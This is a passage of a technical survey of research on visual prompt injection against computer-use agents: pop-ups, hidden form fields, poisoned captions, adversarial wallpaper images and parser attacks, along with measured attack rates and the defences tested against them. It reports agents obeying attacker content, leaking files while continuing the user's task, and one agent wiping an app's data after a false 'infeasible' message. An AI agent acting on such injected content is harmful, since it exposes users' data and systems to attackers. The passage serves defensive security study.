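More recent tests assume the attacker has less information. In *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), the attacker knows neither the user's request nor which agent is in use. The 306 test cases run on copies of five platforms. The attack is a pop-up on the Amazon, Booking and BBC pages, and a message on Messenger and in email. It succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's task, such as sending a private file to an outsider, so a click alone doesn't count. Three language models judge success by majority vote.

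Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked by coordinate in Anthropic's computer-use framework and worked with numbered elements in browser-use, an open-source library.

| Platform | Attacker's task completed, coordinates (%) | Attacker's task completed, numbered elements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (pop-up) | 31.7 | 100.0 |
| Booking (pop-up) | 36.7 | 98.3 |
| BBC (pop-up) | 16.7 | 96.5 |
| Messenger (chat message) | 46.2 | 16.7 |
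| Email | 37.2 | 36.7 |

The pop-up rows aren't strong evidence against numbered elements, because Anthropic's framework included a defence against prompt injection that browser-use lacked, and the two agents faced different malicious tasks. The test pages may also have made the pop-up too easy to choose. Cao and colleagues built the product and news pages from screenshots of the real sites and placed the pop-ups on top. A DOM script can't find links or buttons inside an image, so it probably had little to number except the pop-up, which would make K in the formula above close to 1.

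The benchmark supports the earlier finding about the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of the email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Sending something is a natural part of replying. An attacker who sends the same message to thousands of agents will reach some whose task fits the attack.

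The best comparison of the two kinds of agent is *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), which tests the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, once with coordinates and once with a numbered list of elements. The pop-ups in the study look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again or to confirm that the visitor is human. The harmful part is where the button leads, which the screenshot doesn't show. The basic pop-ups use the same wording on all ten websites, so they don't include a tag number or anything about the user's request.

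Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of runs with the coordinate agent and 89.3% with the numbered one. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the attacker's file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission. Each figure covers 540 runs.

In 2024, a screenshot agent rarely managed to click a pop-up that didn't include its position in the text. Qwen3-VL-8B found the button without that help. Coordinate agents used to be accidentally protected because they were bad at locating elements on the screen, and they have lost that protection as models have improved.

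The high rates also depend on the test pages, which again consist of a screenshot with a pop-up on top, so the agent had little else to click. The notices also resemble those on real websites, which ask visitors to sign in or prove that they are human. An agent that always refused such requests would fail at many legitimate tasks.

### Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups

The simplest defence is to add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues told their agents to ignore pop-ups, but the attack success rate (ASR) changed little. On OSWorld, it rose from 93.3% to 95.9% for screenshot agents and from 91.8% to 93.4% for those using tags. On VisualWebArena, it fell from 62.1% to 60.3%. They suspect that the models couldn't tell a pop-up from any other element.

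A second warning also told the agents to ignore on-screen instructions about where to click. This lowered ASR on OSWorld to 52.0% for screenshot agents and 72.3% for those using tags, but ASR on VisualWebArena was still 60.2%. The warning could make an agent ignore useful directions, such as a form's explanation of how to submit it.

Repeating the warning at every step worked better for the screenshot agent, the only kind the researchers tried it on. The agent then clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks. After a small change to the pop-up's wording, the figure went back up to 44%, although the agent clicked a pop-up in only 10.4% of individual steps.

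Warnings did no better in later tests. Cao and colleagues found that a defensive prompt helped some combinations of model and platform and hurt others. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the 2024 warning, the attack succeeded slightly more often. With the warning, it succeeded in 98.7% of runs with coordinates and 91.9% of runs with numbered elements.

In *LaSM*, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the same warning on two small open models, with mixed results. They put pop-ups in 12 styles on 200 screenshots and counted a defence as successful only if the model chose to close the pop-up. When the pop-up's text was unrelated to the request, the warning raised the success rate of Qwen2-VL-7B from 18.9% to 39.5% but lowered that of LLaVA-v1.6 from 68.6% to 28.7%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring. A model that follows an instruction to ignore pop-ups may click on the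 page behind one instead of closing it. The test counts that click as a failure, so subtracting these success rates from 100 doesn't give an ASR.

Suggesting that the model close the page if it saw nothing useful raised the rates to 96.3% and 84.7%. But every screenshot in that test had a pop-up, and the researchers report that the advice was much less reliable on screens with other working buttons.

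The defence in *LaSM* changes the model instead of its instructions. It multiplies the weights in a band of layers by a factor slightly above 1, which directs more of the model's attention to the close button. With this change, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 66.4% of the unrelated pop-ups. In a test on phone tasks, described in the paper's supplement, another open model completed all 224 tasks when there were no pop-ups. With pop-ups, it completed 18.8% of them without the defence and 30.4% with it, so most tasks still failed. The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers who rent a commercial model can't use it.

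Separate detectors can mistake legitimate notices for attacks. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues trained a detector on their own attack pages, and it stopped every attack. But it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with the coordinate-based agent and 76.7% with the agent that used numbered tags.

### Injection scores for current models

The largest commercial models are probably harder to fool than an open model with 8 billion parameters. According to Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection, in which the malicious instruction is in content the model reads, and 99.99% against direct injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test covered, without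 the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production.

These are general scores, so they can't be compared with the 2024 rates for pop-ups. An agent also reads a lot of outside content, so an attacker may get many attempts. If 2.87% of injections succeeded and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 25% chance of at least one success.

Scores against fixed attacks can also overstate an agent's resistance. *SIR* (2026) tested three leading computer-use agents with an attacker that learns from its failed attempts, and found that this attacker could still succeed against agents that seemed robust to fixed injections. The agents also finished the user's own task in 87.5% to 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the agent, so the user would have seen the expected result.

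## Attacks through the text attached to a tag

A pop-up that says only "click here" works on a tagged agent because the model can read the pop-up's number from the screen. An attack through the candidate list is more direct because each line already pairs a number with a description. An attacker who supplies the description doesn't need to know the number.

On the example shopping page, the photo of the glass kettle has tag 8. Suppose Seller B gets a false claim into the photo's description, such as that this kettle is now the cheapest. The software writes the claim beside tag 8, or beside tag 11 if a cookie notice pushes the photo's number up to 11. Randomising the numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the software always pairs the description with the right element.

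The words in the list come from several sources, and a person looking at the page can't see most of them.

| Text in the list | Who controls it | Visible on the page? |
|---|---|---|
| Titles, posts and button names | The shop, or the user who posted them | Usually |
| Alt text, the written substitute for an image | The site, sometimes using the uploader's words | No |
| Accessibility labels | The site's developers and any outside code they use | No |
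| Machine-written captions | A captioning model, working from the uploader's image | No |

The pop-ups often worked without their alt text because the image showed the same message. Other attacks depend almost entirely on the attached text.

### An altered photo and its caption

VisualWebArena's agents can get image descriptions from a separate captioning model. Developers often run an open model for this, so an attacker can download the same weights and mount a white-box attack on the captioner, even if the main model's weights are secret. The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation to a product photo, which makes the captioner output the attacker's text instead of a description. The agent's software then passes that text to the main model.

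Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested this with 200 attack tasks on VisualWebArena. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can change one image or one piece of text in their own listing. The altered image covers less than 5% of the screenshot. Depending on the task, the attacker tries to give the agent a false belief, such as a wrong price or mileage, or to make it take an action, such as putting the item in the basket or upvoting a post.

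A script checked the site's final state or the agent's answer to see whether the attacker had succeeded. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack, and started each run on a page with the attacker's content. The ASR therefore leaves out cases in which an agent never opens the attacker's listing. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| What the attacker changes | Source of the captions | Captions that carry the attacker's message (%) | ASR (%) |
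|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the listing | – | – | 40 |
| Photo, using the captioner's weights | Separate captioner | 92 | 31 |
| Photo, without the agent's weights | GPT-4o itself | 38 | 19 |
| Photo, without the agent's weights | No captions | – | 10 |

With the older GPT-4V as the main model, the attack on the separate captioner succeeded in 67% of tasks.

The drop from 31% to 10% overstates the captioner's effect, because the two figures come from different attacks. In the last two rows, the attacker computes the changes on CLIP, a family of open models that match images with text, and relies on those changes also affecting GPT-4o. Comparing those two rows is fairer, and it shows captions raising the rate from 10% to 19%. One likely reason is that GPT-4o receives only the photo when it writes a caption, while in a screenshot the photo is a small part of a crowded picture.

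Accurate text can also protect the agent. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues put an altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank page and asked the model to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. When the pictures were smallest relative to the page, the attack succeeded 29% of the time without other text and 13% of the time with text describing the original picture. Removing all descriptions would therefore also remove some protection.

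To find out where an attack gains or loses strength, Wu and colleagues assign a number to each connection e between two components:

λ(e) = the average of AdvIn(c)

Here c is whatever passes along the connection, such as a caption. AdvIn(c) is 1 if a component that followed c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.92 between the captioner and GPT-4o, and 0.31 after GPT-4o, so the model acted on about a third of the bad captions (0.31 / 0.92 ≈ 0.34). The researchers guess that GPT-4o resisted more often than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources.

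A second model that reviews the agent's work can lower or raise the attack success rate, depending on the caption it receives. With an honest caption, the rate fell from 31% to 25%. With the attacker's caption, it rose to 36% because the reviewer approved some bad actions and rejected some good ones. An agent that reuses one caption for both models would give the reviewer the attacker's caption.

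### Form fields that people can't see

In *EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) attacked the page's code instead of its images. The attacker must control the site's code, either as a dishonest developer or by contaminating a programming library that honest developers use. But the attacker doesn't know what the user has asked for.

The attack adds a transparent form field near a real one, such as the box for a recipient's name, and labels the added field as the right place for that information. If the agent types there, the page sends the text to the attacker and removes the field. The agent then carries on with its task.

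Liao and colleagues tested SeeAct, which plans an action from the screenshot and then picks the element from a text list. With a transparent field on the page, GPT-4V's plan is still to type the recipient's name into the recipient field. But the list now contains two such fields, and the attacker's has the more persuasive label.

The test used 177 steps involving personal data, taken from recorded tasks on real websites. An attack succeeded only if the agent chose the false field and typed the correct data into it. With GPT-4V, the attack success rate reached 70% for the most effective of 24 combinations of field design and location, while the averages for the three designs ranged from 38% to 45%. A false field just above the real one worked best, perhaps because the model tends to choose the first suitable candidate it reads.

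The attack worked better on more capable models. A model that can't find the recipient field also has trouble finding a copy of it. A small LLaVA model completed 10% of the steps correctly without an attack, and the highest ASR against it was 16%. For GPT-4V, the figures were 78% and 70%.

Liao and colleagues also tried to make the agent type the user's whole request, which reveals more than a single name or email address. This never worked with a transparent field, because GPT-4V had already planned to type only a name before it received the false label. In this agent, hidden text could change where the data went but not which data the agent decided to enter. When the researchers made the text faintly visible, it appeared in the screenshot, where it could change the plan, and the attack success rate rose to 16%.

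The attack was hard to detect. VirusTotal, which scans files and websites for malware, flagged none of the altered pages, which contained ordinary sentences rather than malicious code. The agents usually continued their tasks normally after the leak. A careful person might notice the gap the field creates, but Liao and colleagues fitted the field into five pages with almost no visible change, and the attack worked on four of them. Three warnings about prompt injection made almost no difference to ASR, even though they told the agent to rely on the screenshot.

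SeeAct doesn't draw tags on the screenshot in this setup, so these rates don't directly apply to agents that do. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that EIA's false field doesn't appear in the text list that accompanies a tagged screenshot. An agent that can act only on tagged elements couldn't choose it. This protection depends on the tagging software leaving out invisible elements. A script that checks only an element's type could tag the field and copy its label into the list.

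### Does the kind of input matter?

Much malicious text is visible on the page. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents against short, human-written instructions that an attacker posts as a user of a forum or in a problem report on a software-development site. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", and it should weaken as agents improve. Such a post can reach a model through the screenshot, the accessibility tree, the page code and the list of tagged elements, so we can't tell from the 86% figure how much tags contribute.

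In *Hijacking JARVIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of input more directly. They changed only parts of phone screens that outsiders can normally fill, such as posts and product descriptions. Their software made each change in both the screenshot and the list of screen elements. The "misleading rate" in the table is the share of cases in which the agent took the action the false content called for.

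| Model | Text only (%) | Screenshot only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2 | 42.3 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3 | 21.8 | 23.2 |

All three models were easiest to mislead when they received both the picture and the text. Liu, Li and colleagues suggest that the text seems to confirm what the picture shows, although both come from the same attacker. Without an attack, adding the picture helped Claude, which chose the right action and element in 82.3% of cases with both inputs, compared with 72.7% from text alone. Under attack, Claude was about equally accurate with or without the picture, while GPT-4o did worse with both inputs than with text alone.

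Misleading content can do more damage than a single wrong click. In one run, an agent asked to delete a recipe from a phone app saw a false message that the task was infeasible. It concluded that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and cleared all the app's data, which deleted every recipe.

A study of mobile agents by Yang, Lin and colleagues gives some evidence in favour of tags. It includes AppAgent, which uses tags together with the phone's XML file, and MobileAgent, which recognises text in the screenshot and taps at the matching position. The figures are attack success rates on test phones.

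| Attack | MobileAgent (%) | AppAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious app's icon shows a popular app's name | 83.3 | 0 |
| The wallpaper shows a popular app's name | 100 | 0 |
| A product photo contains an instruction to buy the product | 100 | 100 |
| Text on the screen triggers a command in the agent's software | 100 | 100 |
| A malicious app asks for the user's request | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Yang, Lin and colleagues credit AppAgent's two zeros to Set-of-Mark. This is plausible for the wallpaper, because a word in the background isn't clickable and gets no number. But AppAgent also has the XML file, which may be enough for it to tell a real app from a fake one. Tags didn't help when the attacker's words belonged to a product the agent could legitimately choose.

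Neither phone study isolated the effect of tags. Liu, Li and colleagues used a different agent for each kind of input, and AppAgent differs from MobileAgent in more than its tags. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to run one agent on the same attacks with and without numbers on the screenshot, keeping the text the same.

### Searching the text for instructions

One defence is to scan every piece of text before the model reads it. *WAInjectBench* tested such detectors on 991 malicious texts from published attacks and 2,707 harmless ones. One of the two best detectors uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a malicious instruction. The last column shows how often at least one of five detectors raised an alarm.

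| Malicious text | GPT-4o detector (%) | Any of five detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with an instruction | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Captions without an instruction | 0 | 8.3 |
| EIA labels with an instruction | 91.9 | 100 |
| EIA labels without an instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Forum posts and problem reports from WASP | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| Pop-up text | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The detectors mostly look for commands, but an attack can use a false description instead. Of the 298 malicious captions in the collection, 204 contain no explicit instruction. If a caption gives the wrong colour for a motorcycle, the detector would need the photo to find the error. Attackers can also make a detectable attack harder to catch by rewriting its commands as statements. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed the explicit instructions from the WASP texts but kept their purpose, the GPT-4o detector's success rate fell from 70%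 to 36%.

Scanning the images fills only some of these gaps. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the screenshots with pop-ups, whose text the text detectors had almost always missed, but none of those with altered product photos. In the test by Liu, Li and colleagues, a detector based on GPT-4o mini flagged 98.3% of pop-ups but only 37.9% of screens where the false text looked like part of the app. It also flagged 10.3% of screens without an attack.

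False alarms add up because a page contains many texts. The five text detectors together flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and problem reports. The pages in that part of the collection had 6.717 such texts on average, so if errors are independent, the share of harmless pages with at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717 ≈ 15.5%

An agent that stopped at every alarm would abandon about one harmless page in six.

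### Comparing the description with the screen

A false caption is easier to detect when it can be compared with its photo. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each image separately and replace the existing caption if the two disagreed. This reduced the success of the attack on the captioner to nearly zero. Telling the model to trust the image over the text did not help, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the text lowered the attack success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

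The check takes many calls to the model, since each image needs its own call and 70% of the pages in the test had more than ten images. An attacker can also adapt to the check: changes computed on CLIP put the attacker's message in 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so Wu and colleagues put the upper limit for an attack's success rate against the checked agent at 38%. They didn't measure the actual rate, but the closest result is the 19% for agents that use GPT-4o's captions.

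Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, apply a similar idea to each action. Before a click, separate programs check the DOM, the text visible in the screenshot and the accessibility tree. The click goes ahead only if there is evidence that an element with the stated label exists at that position, that the label fits the task and that its source is trusted. The model's statements don't count as evidence. A source counts as trusted only if at least one program reports a trusted origin and none reports an untrusted one.

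If the programs make independent errors, the chance that a false claim gets past all of them is at most

ε₁ × ε₂ × ε₃

where each ε is the chance that one program wrongly accepts it. With a 10% error rate for each, the product is 0.1%. In a test on 200 tasks made for the study, none of the 140 unsafe actions passed and all 60 harmless tasks succeeded. When the system consulted only one source, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got through. In a smaller browser test, no unsafe action passed, but only 85.7% of the harmless tasks succeeded.

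The errors won't be independent if one attacker controls all three sources, as a site owner does. When the researchers attacked several sources together on a system without their added safeguards, every attempt succeeded.

The comparison should work well against EIA, whose field is in the code but not in the screenshot. It's less useful against a seller who lies consistently, because if the title, photo and alt text all present a glass kettle as steel, the descriptions match the screen even though they're false.

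### Marking what outsiders wrote

Liu, Li and colleagues tried training a model to ignore false content. After ordinary training on phone tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false content in 46.4% of cases, up from 27.9%. Adding attacks to the training data lowered the rate to 33.0%, still above the original rate, although the model also chose the right action more often than before.

They recommend that agents track where information comes from. An operating system could let app developers mark the source of each interface element, and the agent could then give a message from the system more weight than the same words in a stranger's post. They also want agents to ask the user before risky steps, such as deleting data.

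On the shopping page, the shop knows that Seller B supplied the photo with tag 8, and the candidate list could include a label with that information beside the description. A seller couldn't change the label without breaking into the shop's system. But labels don't help against a dishonest site owner, who can mark anything as trusted. The model also has to act on them, and in the pop-up tests, agents still clicked the pop-up most of the time when its alt text identified it as an advertisement.

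Withholding all outside text from the agent would be safer but would make many tasks impossible. For example, an agent can't find the cheapest kettle without reading what sellers write. Liao and colleagues raise a related problem with training models to ignore instructions in page content. Legitimate labels also contain instructions about what to type and where, so an agent that ignored them would have trouble filling in an ordinary form.

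## Altered images that must pass through the screen parser

The altered product photos in VisualWebArena worked mainly by putting a false caption in the candidate list. Aichberger and colleagues instead tried to take over the main model directly. Their attacker controls one image on the user's screen, such as a desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, and adds an adversarial perturbation to it. When the agent takes a screenshot during an unrelated task, the image is meant to make the model write the attacker's commands instead of its own next action. The agent's software then runs those commands.

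The agent never has to click the image, so the image doesn't need a tag, and a tag would interfere with it. But the attacker can't edit the boxes and candidate list that the agent's screen parser adds before the model receives the screenshot.

### Two conditions on the image

The parser g turns a screenshot s into two outputs:

g(s) = (b, t)

Here b is a picture that contains only the numbered boxes, and t is the candidate list. The software lays b over the screenshot s to make the tagged picture, l(s, b). The attacker changes the screen by adding δ, which is zero outside R, the region the image covers.

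One condition is that no box may fall inside the image:

b ⊙ 1ᴿ = 0

The mask 1ᴿ is 1 at every pixel in R and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. The software draws its boxes last, so a box across the image would cover some of the altered pixels. If the parser finds an element in the image, the attacker has to choose another one.

The other condition is that the altered screen must give the same parser output as the original:

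g(s + δ) = g(s)

Otherwise the model would receive boxes and text that the attacker hadn't planned for. Even one extra box far from the image could add a line to the list and change the numbers of other elements.

When both conditions hold, the attacker can predict what the model will see:

l(s + δ, b) = l(s, b) + δ

Altering the screen and then tagging it produces the same image as tagging it first and then altering it, so the attacker can treat the parser's output as fixed.

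An attacker can't compute a perturbation through the parser in the usual way because the parser isn't differentiable. The usual method requires an output that shifts gradually as the pixels change, but a parser's output changes in jumps. Most slight changes to a pixel have no effect, and then one more makes a box appear or turns one word into another, so the attacker can't tell from the output which way to adjust the pixels.

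The conditions don't apply to every agent. SeeAct plans its next action from a plain screenshot, and *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) targets that step with altered adverts. By contrast, an agent that makes tags from the DOM draws a box around any picture that is also a link, as most adverts and product photos are, so an attacker who needs a picture without a box would have to find one that isn't clickable.

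### Why small changes rarely move a box

While altering their images, Aichberger and colleagues regularly checked the parser's output, mainly for new boxes inside the image, and never found a violation. They attribute this to the small size of the changes.

A rough calculation shows why. A detector gives each possible box a score and keeps the boxes above a threshold, say 0.5. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values, and a small change to any of them can raise or lower one box's score by 0.0001. If the changes have nothing to do with the detector, about half raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically around

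√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01

A box with a score of 0.9 stays, and one with a score of 0.1 stays out. But if the attacker chooses the direction of every change to suit the detector, the effects add up:

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1

That is enough to create or remove any box. Real detectors don't simply add up pixels, and the changes in this study were aimed at the language model rather than random. Still, the calculation explains how a parser can be unaffected by one altered image and fail on another that looks just as harmless.

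A parser that tolerates tiny changes to an image can still fail without an attack. *UIAnchor* (2026), which describes a phone agent, warns that detector-based parsers such as OmniParser can fail when the style of the icons or the app changes.

### One image for one screen, or for many

The tests used the Windows Agent Arena agent with OmniParser and Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of open models from Meta. The main model had 11 billion parameters. The image covered about one-seventh of the screen and appeared either in the centre of the wallpaper or in the first post of a Bluesky feed. In each place, the researchers tried two attacks, one to make the agent open a website of the attacker's choice and one to make it overload the computer's memory.

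They made the images using 12 tasks and 12 screens per place, then tested them on another 12 tasks and 12 screens. The test screens had desktop icons in different positions or different posts further down the feed, but the image stayed in the same place.

Each model answer counted as one attempt, which succeeded only if it matched the attacker's text exactly. The results depend on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, while at 1 it samples from its full probability distribution. The table gives success rates in percent, with ranges where several images or models were tested.

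| Image made for | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task and screen | Same task and screen | 100 | 100 |
| One task and screen | New tasks, same screen | 57–100 | 31–66 |
| One task and screen | Same task, new screens | 0 | 0 |
| Many tasks and screens | New tasks and screens | 100 | 75–90 |
| Many tasks and screens | New tasks and screens, different parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |
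| Many tasks and screens, three models | New tasks and screens, same three models | 100 | 93–96 |
| Many tasks and screens, three models | New tasks and screens, a fourth model | 0 | 0 |

An image made for one screen worked only on that screen, and even rearranging the desktop icons made it fail. Making the image for many screens at once fully solved this problem at temperature 0.

The lower rates at temperature 1 follow from the length of the attacker's text. If the text has L tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of p, the chance of writing the whole text by sampling is

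pᴸ

The chance of sampling all 40 tokens correctly is about 67% if each has a probability of 0.99, but only 1.5% if each has a probability of 0.9. At temperature 0, the correct token only has to be the most likely one at each position. The agent in this study became unreliable at temperature 1, so real agents probably run at low temperatures.

The attack also has to work in the middle of a task, when the model's input includes a record of earlier steps. In one test, the user asked for a summary of the latest posts on Bluesky, and the agent started from an empty desktop and took one to ten steps to reach the page. On new screens at temperature 0, the attack succeeded in 67% of attempts for one behaviour and 42% for the other, compared with 100% when the image was on the screen from the start.

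### The exact model matters more than the exact parser

To test a different parser, Aichberger and colleagues replaced OmniParser with Grounding DINO and Tesseract. The new parser found different elements and described them differently, but the images still worked in 40% to 98% of attempts on new screens at temperature 0. On the screens used to make the images, they worked in 69% to 99% of attempts, so part of the loss came from the new screens.

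The attack failed when the researchers changed the model. They had made one image for three Llama models, including the 90-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. When they tried the image on the version of that model without the instruction training, it never succeeded, at any temperature, whether the tasks and screens were new or old. The attacker therefore needed to know the exact version of the model, but not which parser the agent used.

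Changing the parser isn't quite comparable to changing the model, because a new parser changes only part of the model's input, while a new model changes how the agent processes all of it. On the Bluesky page, the candidate list made up about a third of the text, and the agent's standing instructions stayed the same. The study also covers just two parsers in a single agent, so a parser that describes the screen very differently could do more to stop the attack. The images only had to avoid OmniParser's boxes, and if the second parser drew boxes on them, that would explain some of the attack's failures with that parser.

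The evidence that the image doesn't transfer to other models comes from only one unseen model, but it was a close relative of one the image had been made for. If the image couldn't work there, it probably wouldn't work on a model from another company. However, the scoring counted nearly correct answers as failures, and the researchers found that the image did make the attacker's text slightly more likely on this fourth model.

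Attacks with looser goals do transfer to other models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports altered images that succeeded against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in up to 93% of cases, although the attacker had computed them without querying those models. That attack seems to aim to make a model misinterpret a picture, and a misinterpretation can be worded in many ways, whereas Aichberger and colleagues needed dozens of exact tokens in a row. Han and colleagues, whose attack only has to make the agent choose the attacker's item, also report success on models they hadn't used to make the image. So attackers may need to know the exact model mainly when they want to dictate commands.

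All the successful attacks in Aichberger and colleagues' study required the model's weights, which anyone can download for Llama but not for the leading commercial models. They point out that an attacker who posts an image widely can accept a very low success rate. If 300 million people used agents, each agent encountered the image once, and one encounter in a million succeeded, the attack would compromise 300 computers. But it could compromise only computers whose agents run one of the targeted models.

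The position of the image may matter as much as the model. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested altered images on web pages and moved one of them. The image made the model write the attacker's text in 11 of 12 attempts in its original position, but in none of 96 attempts across eight nearby positions. Aichberger and colleagues never moved their images, so their success on "new screens" doesn't mean that the same wallpaper would work on a monitor of a different shape, or the same post further down the feed.

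### From the model's answer to the computer

In 600 cases with five open models, Liu, Sun and colleagues measured the difference between an exact match in the text and damage to the computer. They used an image made for each model, and the cases combined 15 harmful goals with two kinds of web page and four harmless user tasks.

| Model | Model writes the attacker's text (%) | Software recognises the action (%) | Computer actually changes (%) |
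|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| All cases | 84.5 | 47.0 | 20.3 |

A study that counted only text would have rated UI-TARS the most vulnerable model, although no attack on it had any real effect. Some answers came in a format that the agent's software couldn't read. In other cases, the software typed the command into the wrong window or carried out the steps in the wrong order.

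Fewer of Aichberger and colleagues' attacks would fail because of formatting, since they counted an answer as a success only if it matched a complete program that the agent's software can run. Some attacks could still fail during execution, such as when a program opens too slowly, so their 100% success rate is an upper limit on actual harm.

The successful cases were hard to notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied a sensitive file for the attacker and then went back to the user's task of installing a program.

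### Defences

Aichberger and colleagues suggest several defences but didn't test them. One is a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, so an altered image can't affect it. It should catch an agent that opens an unrelated website when asked to rename a file. It would be less useful on the shopping page. If the user wants the cheapest kettle and the model outputs "click [9]", the checker can't judge the number without the candidate list. Even with the list, it couldn't tell the two buttons apart, because both are described as "Add to basket".

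They also suggest having the agent compare its next action with the task and the current situation. But if the same model makes this comparison with the altered image still in its input, the image could affect the result.

A third idea is to crop, blur or compress the screenshot before the model sees it. This should weaken a perturbation, which depends on exact pixel values, but it also makes small text and icons harder for both the parser and the model to read. Han and colleagues report such a trade-off for what they call adaptive defences, which weakened their attack only when the agent also became much worse at its normal tasks.

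Developers could also train models on such images. Adel Bibi, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that retraining on stronger patches would add "a layer of defense". Switching parsers would be a poor substitute, since the attack still worked at least 40% of the time at temperature 0 after the switch.

Other protections apply after the model has answered. Liu, Sun and colleagues recommend strict limits on opening terminals, copying files and changing settings, with extra confirmation from the user. This confirmation helps only if users can see what they are approving. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking an element but didn't say which element or why, so users couldn't tell a legitimate click from one the attacker had caused.

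Until better defences exist, Aichberger and colleagues advise people to avoid such agents or run them in a virtual machine that holds no sensitive data.

### Attacking the parser itself

An attacker could also aim the perturbation at the parser. The parser might then miss button 7 on the shopping page, leaving the model no tag for the right answer, or detect a button that isn't there inside an advert, giving the model a wrong tag to choose. Many agents combine an open parser with a commercial model, so the attacker could have the parser's weights but not the model's.

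As of December 2026, no published attack appears to use an altered image to hide elements from a tagged agent's screen parser or make it report elements that don't exist. The closest test is *Magnetic Ads*, a student project by Navot at the University of Washington. Navot trained a small version of YOLOv8, the detector family that OmniParser uses, to find the search bar and three kinds of shopping button on three websites. Navot then made small changes to an advert that caused the detector to report all of these elements inside it, although the advert still looked normal. The altered advert also worked on other pages and in other positions, but not at other screen resolutions.

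This is weak evidence about real parsers. Navot trained the detector on only about 60 screenshots, and no agent acted on the false buttons. OmniParser would also be harder to fool because a separate model describes what its detector finds, so a false box on an advert for a laptop might get the description "laptop" instead of "Add to basket". Hiding a button with words on it would mean fooling the text recogniser as well as the detector, while hiding a basket icon without text would mean fooling only the detector.

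Older research on ad blockers suggests that both kinds of attack are possible. Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, studied programs that find adverts by their appearance, including detectors that work on screenshots of whole pages. They could alter images to hide adverts from these programs or to make the programs mistake ordinary content for adverts. In one example, a user uploads an altered picture to Facebook, and the ad blocker removes another person's post next to it. If screen parsers have the same weakness, a seller could alter their own photo so that a competitor's button loses its tag.

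The attacker may instead be able to plant a backdoor in the detector before the developer installs it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes this attack on Grounding DINO, the detector in the second parser that Aichberger and colleagues tested. The study concerns general object detection, not interfaces.

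Attackers have had little reason to go to this trouble, because it is easier to draw a visible false element. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) adds plausible icons and buttons to screenshots to draw clicks away from the right target. A parser that puts a box around such a button is working correctly, because the button looks like any other. A DOM script has a small advantage here. If an advert with three painted buttons is a single linked image, the script would give it one tag, while a parser that sees only pixels could give it three.

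## Altered images when tag numbers change, and the effect of randomising them

Aichberger and colleagues' images made the model write whole commands, so it didn't matter which tags were on the screen. A seller who only wants the agent to click a certain product needs the model to answer with that product's tag, but the agent's software assigns the tag number long after the seller has uploaded the photo.

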